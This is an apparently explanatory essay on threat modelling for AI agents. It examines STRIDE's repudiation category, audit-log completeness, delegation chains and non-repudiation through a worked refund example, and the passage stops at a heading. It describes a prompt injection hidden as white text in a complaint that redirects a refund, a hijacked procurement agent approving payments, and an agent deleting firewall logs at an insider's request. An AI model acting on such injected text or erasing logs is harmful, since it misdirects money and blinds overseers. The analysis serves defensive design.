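# Threat modelling for AI agents beyond STRIDE: repudiation and accountability

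## Agents, threat models and repudiation

Threat modelling is a structured way to find what can go wrong in a system before somebody attacks it or it fails. Engineers draw the system, write down what an attacker or an accident could do to each part, and change the design where the risks worry them. The best-known method, STRIDE, came from Microsoft in 1999 and is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. One of these, repudiation, means doing something and later denying it when nobody can prove otherwise.

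An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, often with stored memory and credentials. Microsoft devised STRIDE for operating systems, mail servers and office programs, none of which choose their own steps or delegate work to other agents. When an agent sends a wrong payment, the user may never have asked for it, and the records may contain neither the user's request nor the reason the agent paid. A threat modelling method is useful here if it reveals in advance that nobody could later show what the agent did, on whose authority and why.

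### One action, from request to log entry

Suppose that Dana, who runs customer support for a shop that sells lamps online, types a request to an agent: refund the customer whose lamp arrived broken this morning. Dana is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent acts. (An organisation can be a principal too.)

The application sends the model her sentence as part of one text that also contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and whatever the application has stored from earlier conversations. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents from a software security non-profit, lists the parts of such a system: the application, one or more models, the services that the application can call, external storage for long-term memory, and other data sources. The model returns a plan to find the complaint, find the order, refund the money and write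 to the customer. No programmer wrote that sequence, and the same request might produce a different one tomorrow. Joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts attributes such variation to randomness in the model's output and to changes in the surrounding text and environment.

The agent now passes the payment to a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower job. The first agent's model writes the sub-agent a new instruction to refund 86 euros on order 4417 for damaged goods, and this instruction doesn't include Dana's original sentence. Her authority has passed from her to the agent and then to the sub-agent, and it will pass next to a tool. This sequence is called the delegation chain.

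The sub-agent's model only produces a short piece of structured text, containing a function name and some values, and cannot move money itself. Ordinary code reads the text, attaches a credential and sends a request to the payment company. The credential is often not Dana's. Agents often work under non-human identities, such as machine accounts and API keys (secret strings that a program presents where a person would type a password). OWASP warns that these may lack the session-by-session oversight of a human login.

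The payment company's server checks the credential, accepts it and returns 86 euros to a card. This effect takes place on a machine that the shop does not own. The shop's system then writes its log entry: 10:42, account support-agent-2, refund, order 4417, 86.00, success. The entry is accurate, but it does not record Dana, her sentence, the complaint, the plan, or why the model chose order 4417 rather than 4471.

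Suppose the customer's complaint also contains a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction to send the refund to a different card. The model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it may treat the line as part of its instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The person who wrote the line has no access to the payment system, but the agent does. This makes the agent a confused deputy, which is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it, a pattern much older than language models.

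The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger, hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Because each action runs under the trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The attack needs no unusual techniques. Dana's log has the same weakness, because the entry for a hijacked refund could look exactly like the entry for a legitimate one.

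### Four questions and a diagram

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which fifteen practitioners wrote as a common statement of the craft, boils threat modelling down to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates the work on the four questions' wording to 2006–2014 and defends its plainness. People who have never heard of STRIDE can answer "what can go wrong?", and they are often the ones who know the system. The third question allows responses other than repairs. Dana's shop could require a human signature above 50 euros, remove the agent's refund tool, insure against the loss, or accept it.

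In his own version of the fourth question, Shostack asks only whether "we" did a good job. He grants that "good enough" helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run. In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Without such a measure, it is hard to rank methods by their results, so a comparison has to look at what each method requires an analyst to ask.

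To answer the first question, most teams draw a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them. In the refund example, the agent, the sub-agent and the code that sends the payment request are processes. The order database, the agent's memory and the log are data stores. Dana, the customer and the payment company are outside parties, and arrows show the data moving between all of these. Threat modellers add a dotted line, the trust boundary, wherever data or control passes between parts that they trust to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call this the most subjective element of the diagram, and an agent makes it more subjective still. The boundary between the shop and the payment company is easy to place, but it is harder to decide which side of a boundary the complaint belongs on, because it is stored in the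 shop's database but was written by a stranger.

They also give a rule of thumb that data should not flow into a store that nobody reads. The first diagram in their worked example, a sales database, broke this rule because the customer had talked about collecting and analysing the figures but never explicitly about anyone reading the results. The rule is useful for logs, which are also easy to draw with arrows going in and none coming out. An analyst who follows it has to add a reader to the diagram, perhaps an auditor, and can then ask what that reader would need to find.

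### Methods, catalogues and maps

People use the term "threat-modelling framework" for three different things. A method is a procedure that sets out what the analyst does first, what comes next and when to stop. A threat catalogue is a list of known threats to check a system against, without a full procedure for analysing it. A reference architecture is a generic map of the parts that systems of a certain kind usually have, which an analyst can copy and correct. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* sorts techniques by which of the four questions they answer, which works well here. A reference architecture helps with the first question. A catalogue helps with the second, and with the third if it lists remedies. A method should lead the analyst through several of the questions in order.

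Published frameworks seldom fit a single category. OWASP states that its guide to agent threats follows no specific methodology, but the guide does contain the beginning of a procedure. Alongside a reference architecture and a catalogue of seventeen threats with remedies, it includes a few questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory, that direct readers to the relevant entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to carry out threat modelling with up-to-date risk taxonomies, and name OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Both describe what to look for, but an organisation still has to work out how to look for it.

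STRIDE has the same ambiguity. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) observes that people use it as a method for finding threats, a memory aid and a classification. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest form for engineering students, in which the analyst draws the data-flow diagram, splits the system into components, identifies the threats to each, and documents and ranks them. A team that claims to have "done STRIDE" may have completed all these steps or may have only briefly discussed the six threat categories.

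If a catalogue has no entry for lost authority in a delegation chain, a reader who only checks its entries won't be prompted to consider that problem. A method with the same gap in its vocabulary might still lead the analyst to the right arrow on the diagram, with a question that happens to expose the problem.

### STRIDE's six categories

On 1 April 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* presented STRIDE as the model that Microsoft's Security Task Force recommended to every product team. They had in mind products such as Windows NT and 2000, Exchange and Office. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for more than a decade.

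They define a threat more broadly than the examples suggest, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. An agent refunding the wrong order by mistake therefore counts as a threat, even without an attacker. In their 2006 article, Hernan and colleagues paired each STRIDE category with the security property it violates.

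| Category | What happens | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or system | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone alters data without permission, in storage or in transit | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone acts without a trace, or denies an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not see it | Confidentiality |
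| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable or unusable for a time | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains more rights than they should have | Authorization |

### Repudiation and the words around it

The line for repudiation contains two different ideas, both of which were already in the original paper. Kohnfelder and Garg, who called the category "repudiability", described a user who performs an illegal operation that no one can trace, and a user who can deny wrongdoing because no proof exists.

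Untraceability means that an action cannot be linked to its source. Suppose a firm finds a dent in its only van. If the key hangs on an open hook and nobody records who takes it, the firm cannot tell which driver caused the dent, even before anyone has denied causing it.

Suppose instead that a sign-out sheet has Marta's name on it, but she insists that she never took the van and that someone else must have written her name. Anyone could have written it, so nobody can prove her wrong. Repudiation is when a party denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise. The firm then buys a key cabinet that opens only with a personal card and code, and that reports every opening to an outside security company. Marta can still deny taking the van, but an insurer who has never met her or her employer would now have good reason not to believe her. The firm has something close to non-repudiation, which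 is evidence of an action that would convince a third party despite a denial.

The firm still doesn't know what caused the dent. Marta may have misjudged a gatepost, or the brakes may have failed because the garage skipped a service. Attribution means linking the damage to the component or person that caused it. Once the cause is known, someone has to decide whether Marta was allowed to take the van on a Sunday, and whether she, the manager who sent her or the garage should pay. Accountability is the ability to determine whether an action complied with policy and who must answer for it. It depends on auditability, which means the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine both.

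No technology stops a person from denying an action, and the standards define non-repudiation more narrowly than Hernan and colleagues, who gloss it as the property that users "can't perform an action and later deny performing it". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) states that a *non repudiation service* does not prevent a denial and only provides evidence to put before a third party if one occurs. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020) likewise describes the goal as evidence for resolving disputes over whether an event occurred, and leaves the arbitration of those disputes out of its scope. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* adds the condition that the third party was not present and trusts neither side. A log that the shop's own administrator can edit should therefore not satisfy the customer's bank, though it may satisfy the shop.

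Cryptography can partly meet that condition. Under one of the definitions in NIST's *non-repudiation* entry, a third party can verify that data came from the entity that holds a particular private key. In the refund example, that entity is the account support-agent-2, so even a flawless proof can leave the two links between the account and Dana unproven.

The Society of American Archivists' *nonrepudiation* entry cites McCullagh and Caelli, who pointed out in 2000 that in law an alleged signatory can always contest a signature. The grounds include that the signature is forged, or that it is genuine but was obtained through a third party's fraud. Prompt injection looks much like the second ground, since the credential and the request are real but an outsider's deception produced the request.

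Accountability also had a simpler meaning before agents. Shirey defines it as the property that the actions of an entity "may be traced uniquely to that entity", which can then be held responsible. The accompanying note is about human users who know the rules and the penalties for breaking them. If a refund is traced uniquely to support-agent-2, the trace ends at an agent, which cannot be penalised. The definition still works for the tracing, but a further step must link the agent to a person or an organisation that can be held responsible.

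If the 86 euros went to a stranger's card, Dana would truthfully deny having asked for that. Hernan and colleagues wrote that repudiation "is about lying", but the only person lying here is the stranger, who is not a party to the dispute. OWASP's entry, "Repudiation and Untraceability", fits the case better because it is defined by insufficient logging or opaque decisions and requires no denial. The payment company can prove that support-agent-2 sent the request, and Dana does not dispute it. Both sides need to know where the order changed between her sentence and the payment. To find out, they need someone to have kept the complaint as the model received it, the plan, and the instruction that went to the sub-agent.

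## What evidence an accountable agent system must leave

If the customer's bank disputes the 86 euros, somebody has to go through the shop's records and reach a verdict. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from that verdict and work backwards to the evidence it needs. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each letter is the answer to a question:

- s: what happened? (A refund of 86 euros on order 4417.)
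- c: in what context did it happen? (After a refusal, say, or with an approval.)
- ν: did it comply with a stated policy?
- r: which component, or which chain of agents and people, was responsible?
- σ: what protects the record against later changes?

If an auditor lacks any of these answers, the verdict is incomplete or the other side has no reason to trust it. An analyst can also ask all five questions about a design before anything goes wrong, so one way to compare threat modelling methods is by which of these questions each method leads an analyst to ask.

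### Ten actions from one refund

Nian and colleagues attach measures to the five answers, which a small invented log can illustrate. Suppose the shop now requires a supervisor to approve any refund above 50 euros. Dana's request leads to ten actions that matter to the shop's policies, but the log records only completed tool calls. An auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an action: the time, the function, the values passed to it and the result.

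| | Action | Phase | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent searches the complaints | Lookup | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | Agent opens the complaint | Lookup | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | Agent looks up order 4417 | Lookup | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | Agent checks the delivery record | Lookup | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | Agent passes the refund to the sub-agent | Delegation | No entry |
| 6 | Sub-agent requests the refund, and the approval rule blocks it | Blocked attempt | No entry |
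| 7 | Supervisor approves the refund | Approval | No entry |
| 8 | Sub-agent requests the refund again, and it goes through | Retry | 3 of 4 |
| 9 | Agent emails the customer | Closing | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | Agent closes the complaint | Closing | 4 of 4 |

The lookup entries lack the search terms and the results. The refund entry has the order and the amount but not the card, so its values are incomplete and count as missing. The email entry lacks the email's text. The log scores as follows.

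| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Share of relevant actions that have any entry | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary fields, over actions that have an entry | 18/28 = 0.64 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of phases that an auditor can identify | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Share of policies that an auditor can settle from the record | 2/4 = 0.50 |
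| Attribution completeness | Share of relevant actions with a full chain back to the principal | 0/10 = 0 |
| Integrity strength | Protection against changes, from level 0 to level 3 | Level 0 |

Coverage and fidelity reveal different faults. A log containing only the entry "a tool ran", repeated ten times, would score 1 for coverage and close to 0 for fidelity.

The phase score is lower than the table of actions might suggest. Three phases have no log entry, and the retry also fails. Action 8 is in the log, but nothing there shows that it was a second attempt, so an auditor would take it for a clean refund. A companion measure, gap burden, counts the steps in the unidentified phases, of which there are four here. If the log shows no approval, neither measure helps an auditor determine whether the approval never happened or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that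 explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, but leave the problem open.

For the policy score, suppose the shop has four rules. A supervisor must approve refunds above 50 euros in advance, a refund must go to the card that paid for the order, no single refund may exceed 200 euros, and the agent may email the customer only after the refund has gone through. The outcome for each rule is comply, violate or undecidable. The log contains the amount and the times, which are enough to decide the 200-euro limit and the email rule. It doesn't contain the approval or the card, so the other two rules are undecidable. The supervisor did approve this refund, but the shop cannot prove it.

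Attribution completeness is zero because each entry names only an account, and none names Dana. Adding her name to every entry raises the score to 0.6, because the measure counts only actions with an unbroken chain from whoever acted back to the principal, and six actions now have one. The refund, the only action that moved money, is still untraceable. Its chain runs from the sub-agent to the agent to Dana, but the log omits the handover, so the chain breaks after the sub-agent.

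The integrity scale has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The shop's log is at this level because it is an ordinary database table. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is tied to the one before it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the shop's system. The other scores mean little at level 0, since an administrator could add the missing approval later.

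A run counts as auditable when the six measures in the table reach minimums the operator has chosen and the gap burden stays below a maximum. Nian and colleagues don't say how to choose these thresholds. If an operator set the minimum for attribution at 0.6, the repaired log would pass on that measure, so an analyst should look at which actions fail as well as how many.

### One missing field

The two undecidable rules illustrate a general proposition. For a policy π, let F be the set of fields needed to decide it, and S the steps whose entries could supply them. For the approval rule, S contains the refunds and the approvals. If some field in F appears in none of the entries for S, then π is undecidable, because deciding it requires every field in F and the entries together lack at least one.

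Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. If the log format has no field for approvals, no one can tell from the log whether a refund was approved, even if it records a million of them. Adding that field and filling it in every time settles the question for future refunds but not for past ones, because later analysis cannot recover information that left no trace anywhere.

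The proposition works in only one direction. Suppose the shop adds an approval field, and the system fills it in for one refund but leaves it blank for the next. The proposition no longer applies, because the field now appears somewhere in the record. But the auditor still can't decide the second case, so filling in such fields must be compulsory.

An analyst can check all this before the system runs by writing down each policy, listing the fields needed to tell whether it was followed, and comparing that list with the log format. Dana's shop would pass a threat modelling method that only checks whether a log exists.

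### Evidence that binds the operator

The bank will not accept a log that the shop can edit as evidence, and research records have the same problem. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) focus mainly on researchers who invent their numbers. They want proof that a reported result came from an actual run, and the researcher must not be able to alter that proof. They extend the idea to agents with a formal definition of non-repudiation.

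The definition starts with a designation D, a rule that selects the actions a system must account for, such as tool calls, messages or the creation of sub-agents. For every selected action that the system executes, the record must contain an entry that binds three things together:

1. the identity of the agent that acted,
2. the content of the action, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time,
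3. the action's position in the order of the session.

If any party, including the agent and its operator, denies or alters any of these after the session, a verifier must reject the record and locate the altered entry. This requirement is stricter than level 3 on the integrity scale, at least as Nian and colleagues word it. A shop that signs its log with its own key could rewrite the log and sign it again. In Keita and Homan's own system, an outside service holds the signing key.

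They also require completeness, meaning that no selected action may take effect before the system has committed its entry. Instructing the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. The action coverage rate is therefore 1 by design for actions in D, with no guarantee for actions outside it. If the shop selected only tool calls, the handover to the sub-agent and the supervisor's approval would go unrecorded. The blocked first attempt would arguably need no entry whatever the shop selected, since the definition covers executed actions.

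When agents create other agents, each entry records the agent that acted and the top-level agent it belongs to, and the entry for a creation also identifies the new sub-agent. An auditor can use these entries to reconstruct the full tree of agents, which would repair the broken link between the sub-agent and the agent in the refund case. The tree does not include Dana, because it starts with the top-level agent.

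The definition covers neither authorisation nor cause. Like the payment company's proof of who sent the request, a flawless record of the hijacked refund would not establish whether Dana had asked for it or whether the hidden line in the complaint caused it. The record might contain a clue, because the complaint is the output of action 2 and a wide enough D would preserve its text.

An auditor also cannot establish what an agent did by running it again. *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*, by Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi, describes earlier systems in which an external auditor checks a tamper-evident log by repeating the computation. Keita and Homan rule this out for agents because their outputs are not reproducible bit for bit, and guarantee only what the system logged at the time.

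### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that their list of five conditions needs no sixth, because any candidate either reduces to one of the five or restricts how an operator may gather evidence. For instance, they count timeliness, meaning the delay before an auditor can detect a violation, as part of policy checking. They admit that this argument is informal and that they have not proved the list complete.

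Research on electronic voting suggests that testing an agent system's accountability mechanisms separately may not show that the whole system is accountable. Many designers of voting systems split the goal of a published result that matches the votes into two smaller properties: each voter can check that her ballot arrived, and anyone can check the count. Küsters and Müller (2017), in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, explain how both can hold while the result is wrong. In a weakened version of the voting system Helios that does not make voters prove their encrypted ballots are valid, one dishonest voter could submit a ballot with negative votes for a candidate. Every honest voter would still find her own ballot, and every observer would confirm the sum. Küsters and Müller recommend testing for the overall property directly. For agents, that would mean a complete audit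 of one deployed system, from evidence to verdict, whereas the experiments in *Auditable Agents* test separate mechanisms.

A refund can pass on all five counts and still be wrong. Suppose the shop repairs its log completely, and the hidden line in the complaint leads the agent to refund order 4471, which belongs to another customer. The supervisor approves, the amount is under 200 euros, the money goes to the card that paid for 4471, and the email follows. The refund satisfies every rule, the chain runs back to Dana, and the signature is valid. The verdict is "comply", although Dana asked for something else.

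The verdict is wrong here because the framework covers only structural policies, which a machine can check from the fields of a record. "Refund the order that the user meant" is not a structural policy. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, and leave such rules as an open problem. A person could still catch the error by comparing Dana's sentence with the order, if the log contains both. So the evidence has to include what a human reader needs to catch such errors, even if no automatic check uses it.

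Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on collecting, keeping and redacting evidence, while *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) lists privacy and accountability as two of six dimensions of a trustworthy agent. These classifications are compatible, since a property can be outside auditability and still matter to trust. In practice, though, privacy conflicts with keeping evidence. To establish what happened to the refund, the shop would have to keep the complaint, the card details and the emails, but data protection law may require it to keep less. If the shop deletes the card number, the card rule becomes undecidable again. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and cryptographic commitments as possible remedies but do not establish which would leave enough evidence for an audit. A log could meet all five conditions and still be unlawful, so a comparison of methods needs to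 assess privacy separately.

### A judge who must name someone

Cryptographers formally defined accountability well before language models could act through tools. In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) applied their definition to contract signing, voting and auctions, and found one protocol unusable in practice. They also proved that verifiability, the ability to check that a protocol has met its goal, is a restricted form of accountability. In the refund example, verifiability would let the bank detect that the money went astray, and accountability would also let it identify who misbehaved.

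Küsters and Müller restate the definition step by step. A judge examines the evidence and issues a verdict made up of statements of the form dis(a), meaning that party a did not follow the protocol. The designers specify in advance which verdicts the judge must be able to reach when a goal fails. Suppose the goal is that refunds reach the right card, and that the shop, a tool vendor and the payment company are involved. The designers could write either of two constraints:

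- wrong card ⇒ dis(shop) | dis(vendor) | dis(payment company)
- wrong card ⇒ dis(shop) ∨ dis(vendor) ∨ dis(payment company)

The upright bars separate different verdicts. The judge must reach at least one of them, and so must name a party. The ∨ signs mean "or" inside a single verdict, which leaves open who misbehaved. Küsters and Müller consider a verdict that uses ∨ too weak for practical use, because no individual party faces consequences.

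The definition also requires the judge to be fair, meaning she blames an honest party only with negligible probability. Backes and colleagues similarly require that an accused party be able to disprove a false accusation. *Auditable Agents* includes no measure of false accusations, which matter when several agents share a credential because the log may then point to an agent that did nothing.

A protocol is accountable with tolerance δ if, whatever an adversary does, the judge fails to reach a required verdict with probability at most δ plus a negligible amount. This bound also differs from the rates for Dana's log, which are averages over one run and don't account for an attacker. A log that covers 999 of 1,000 actions scores 0.999, but one missing action is enough for an attacker who can choose which action goes unrecorded.

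The evidence needed also depends on who the judge is. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) distinguishes a public judge, who relies only on public information, from a local judge, who belongs to one participant and can also use that participant's private data. The shop may be able to satisfy itself about the refund with records that the bank will never see.

The older definition does not fully apply to agents. The statement dis(a) assumes that party a has a prescribed program to follow, as a voting server does. An agent's model chooses its steps as it goes, so a sub-agent that obeys the hidden line has not departed from any fixed sequence. The judge therefore needs a separate statement of what the agent was allowed to do, which the policies in *Auditable Agents* can partly supply. Even with that statement, showing that an agent misbehaved does not show that it caused the failure. Küsters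 and Müller wrote in 2017 that finding a general way to determine who actually caused a goal to fail was tricky and unsolved.

The responsible party may not appear in the delegation chain. Kroll argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems must answer for the outcomes. A chain from the sub-agent back to Dana leaves out the vendor who built the refund tool and the manager who set the approval limit at 50 euros. To find them, an auditor would need the shop's contracts and settings history as well as the log.

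## How STRIDE treats repudiation, and the categories added for agents

An analyst who applied STRIDE to the refund agent before launch would find some of the gaps in the shop's log. In STRIDE, the analyst draws questions from a diagram and a table, and so tends to miss anything missing from either.

### From a diagram to a control

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, divide STRIDE into four steps. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and writes down her assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the connections. She then looks up which of the six categories apply to each element of the diagram. For each match, she works through a tree of typical threats and keeps those possible under her assumptions. Finally, she documents each threat in her team's preferred format.

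This form of the method is called STRIDE-per-element, after the lookup in the second step. Hernan and colleagues published the table below in 2006, except for a later addition for logs.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
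| Data store | | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

The refund diagram has three processes and three outside parties, so the table calls for six repudiation questions, plus one for the log.

The analyst asks whether Dana could deny having requested the refund. She could, because the log contains neither her name nor the text of her request. The analyst records this as a threat and chooses a control, perhaps storing the requester's login and the text of the request with every refund. An ordinary STRIDE question is enough to reveal this serious gap.

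Repudiation is harder to analyse for the sub-agent. The table marks it for repudiation because it is a process, but a sub-agent has no money or reputation to protect and no reason to deny anything. In Hernan and colleagues' example, the denial comes from a person, who uses the process to submit revised sales figures that overwrite the old ones and then claims not to have done it. If the analyst looks for such a person behind the sub-agent, she finds Dana, whom she has already dealt with, and may well move on.

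*Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) splits repudiation by a person or through a process into two main branches. In the first, someone says that an intruder took over their account. Stronger authentication helps against real takeovers, and thorough logging helps against false claims of one. In the second, someone denies sending or receiving a message, or claims that its content changed on the way. Digital signatures are the usual control for these disputes. Shostack warns that any penalty for false claims will also affect innocent customers.

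An analyst can find the threat and still choose the wrong control. For cases where a recipient denies having received data, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Repudiation (STRIDE)*, a practice page for its developers, recommends that the sending application log the source, the time and a summary of what it sent. The shop's original log entry already has all three (support-agent-2, 10:42, and a refund of 86 euros on order 4417), so a team could follow this advice without changing the log.

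### Logs in the table

The 2006 table did not mark data stores for repudiation. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a blog post from the following year, added them because of logs. A log is almost always the control against repudiation elsewhere in the system, which also makes it a target. An attacker who wants to deny an action can flood the log with entries. An analyst who answers the question about Dana with "log it" therefore adds an element that needs its own analysis.

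Shostack applies repudiation to data stores only if they contain logs, and gives those stores a separate threat tree. There may be no logs, or the logs may lack the information a reader needs. They may be so scattered that answering a claim costs too much, or their clocks may be out of sync. They may also omit the information the system relied on when it let someone in. An attacker may tamper with the log, flood it, or use an entry to attack whoever reads it.

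STRIDE works well for some agent threats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A STRIDE analyst who had drawn the firewall log as a data store would have asked who could tamper with it, and the agent, which had write access, would have been an obvious answer.

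The shop's trouble falls under Shostack's second item, logs that lack the information their reader needs. He advises developers to use "scenario analysis", which means thinking through possible disputes in advance. This is sound advice, but it assumes the analyst knows what disputes about agents look like. An analyst who followed the rule and asked the repudiation question only about logs would also skip the agent's memory, which few people would label a log, even though it may contain the only surviving trace of the agent's plan.

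### Accurate entries under a borrowed identity

Suppose the shop has added Dana's name and request to the log, and the hidden line in the complaint then redirects the money to a stranger's card. The log entry names Dana and support-agent-2. Dana made a request and support-agent-2 sent the payment, so the entry is true, but it is misleading because the stranger chose the card.

The procurement scenario in the 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies has the same structure on a larger scale. An attacker acts through a trusted agent, and the audit log looks legitimate. Much of the trouble begins before the attack, when the organisation gives the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly.

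The attacker then uses a low-risk tool to gain the agent's excessive privileges. With carefully worded requests, he gets the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which a normal user could not do, and no alert goes off.

An analyst using STRIDE would find a good part of this. When she considers elevation of privilege, she should ask why a minor tool can reach the payment system, and when she considers spoofing, she should ask how the agent knows who is behind a request. The guidance lists the scenario under privilege risks and attributes it to excessive permissions, implicit trust and weak identity controls.

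The repudiation question is less useful to the analyst. Going through Shostack's tree, she would find that logs exist, that nobody has tampered with them, and that they show a successful authentication. If she asked whether someone could deny approving a payment, the log would show that the procurement agent approved it, but not which request led the agent to do so or where that request came from. An investigator would need both facts, but the analyst would notice they were missing only if she had already thought of a case in which the named account acted on someone else's wishes.

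Shared credentials make this worse. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys more easily when organisations leave them unchanged or share them across several agents. Even when no key is stolen, sharing makes it harder to tell from the record which agent acted. Microsoft's *Repudiation*, a training page, lists "using someone else's account to avoid getting caught" as an example of the threat. An agent normally works through an account that belongs to someone or something else, so its actions can be just as hard to trace even when nobody is trying to hide.

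### Errors that no single element contains

In a second scenario from the same guidance, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. One agent planned, another retrieved information and a third executed the plan, each within a limited scope. Because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, the organisation can't determine which component or design choice caused the error, even when there is no attacker and nobody denies anything.

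In the refund example, suppose a search agent returns unranked complaints about orders 4471 and 4417. A planning agent passes the first one to the sub-agent, which pays the refund. An analyst who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. The search agent's instructions did not require it to rank the results, the planning agent treated them as ranked, and the sub-agent did as instructed.

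Hernan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They could not show that parts which resist a threat individually still resist it together, and they observed that threats often appear only when people combine systems. They usually attribute these threats to the combination breaking an assumption that one of the parts relied on, as happened between the search agent and the planning agent.

Their advice for drawing diagrams can make the problem harder to see. They suggest merging similar elements that use the same technology and lie within the same trust boundary, to keep the diagram manageable. The agent and the sub-agent fit that description, but merging them removes the handover where the order and Dana's authority can go astray.

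If she keeps them separate, the handover is a data flow, which the table doesn't mark for repudiation. She can still find the repudiation threat by examining the process at either end, since the threat tree for processes includes a branch for disputed messages. A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines each exchange between two elements, would lead her to it more directly.

The diagram can also omit the agent's decisions, even if the analyst draws it carefully. It has one arrow for the complaint going into the agent and another for the instruction coming out, but it doesn't show the model choosing order 4417 over 4471, because that happens inside the agent's circle. The analyst could draw planning as a separate process with an arrow to the log, if it occurred to her that somebody might later ask about the plan.

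An agent can also change the system after the analyst has drawn it. Microsoft's 2007 post described the threats to a given design as static, so that a diagram comes with a fixed set of them. That suited a mail server, but some agents create sub-agents while they run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the resulting delegation chains. The table gives the analyst no questions to ask about a sub-agent that did not exist when she drew the diagram.

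### How far the word stretches

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that this criticism takes the word "repudiation" too literally, because the categories are prompts for discussion and a good analyst will still consider repudiation even if a sub-agent cannot lie.

Shostack's later work supports a broad reading. The O'Reilly chapter *Repudiation and Proof*, from one of his books, describes the threat as a party denying some responsibility, and adds that the denial may be true. In his video course *Learning Threat Modeling for Security Professionals*, Shostack gives the example of a bakery that advertises online. An attacker places advertisements through the bakery's account, and the bakery refuses to pay for them. He then asks whether the advertising company logged the right things before the investigation began. Dana's case is the same except that it involves a refund instead of advertisements.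 In both, an outsider misused a real account and the denial is honest.

The broad reading of repudiation also works for agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) builds a threat model for autonomous agents using only the original six STRIDE categories. Its repudiation category includes cases where a human owner does not accept responsibility for what an agent did, which it calls "liability evasion". To counter this, the paper proposes a record that cryptographically ties the agent's actions to a person who delegated the authority. Elevation of privilege covers an agent that exceeds its delegated authority, for instance by overspending its budget.

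However, Ramil and colleagues set out to design an identity system that would close an accountability gap, so they already knew what they were looking for when they mapped the STRIDE categories to a framework with a layer for delegation. Their work shows that the repudiation category can cover the threat. It doesn't show that the category would lead a team to the threat if nobody on the team had thought of it, and the word "repudiation" doesn't help. In a post from his time at Microsoft, Shostack called it an awful name that most people never meet in daily life, and in his later book he says he would drop it from the mnemonic if the alternatives were any better.

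Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to novices who might otherwise overlook whole categories of threat. Novices are also the least likely to read an unfamiliar word like "repudiation" more broadly than its dictionary definition. The same guidance warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will reveal. Thinking that way helps with the hidden line in the complaint, but not with the mix-up between 4417 and 4471, which involved no attacker.

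### How many threats analysts find

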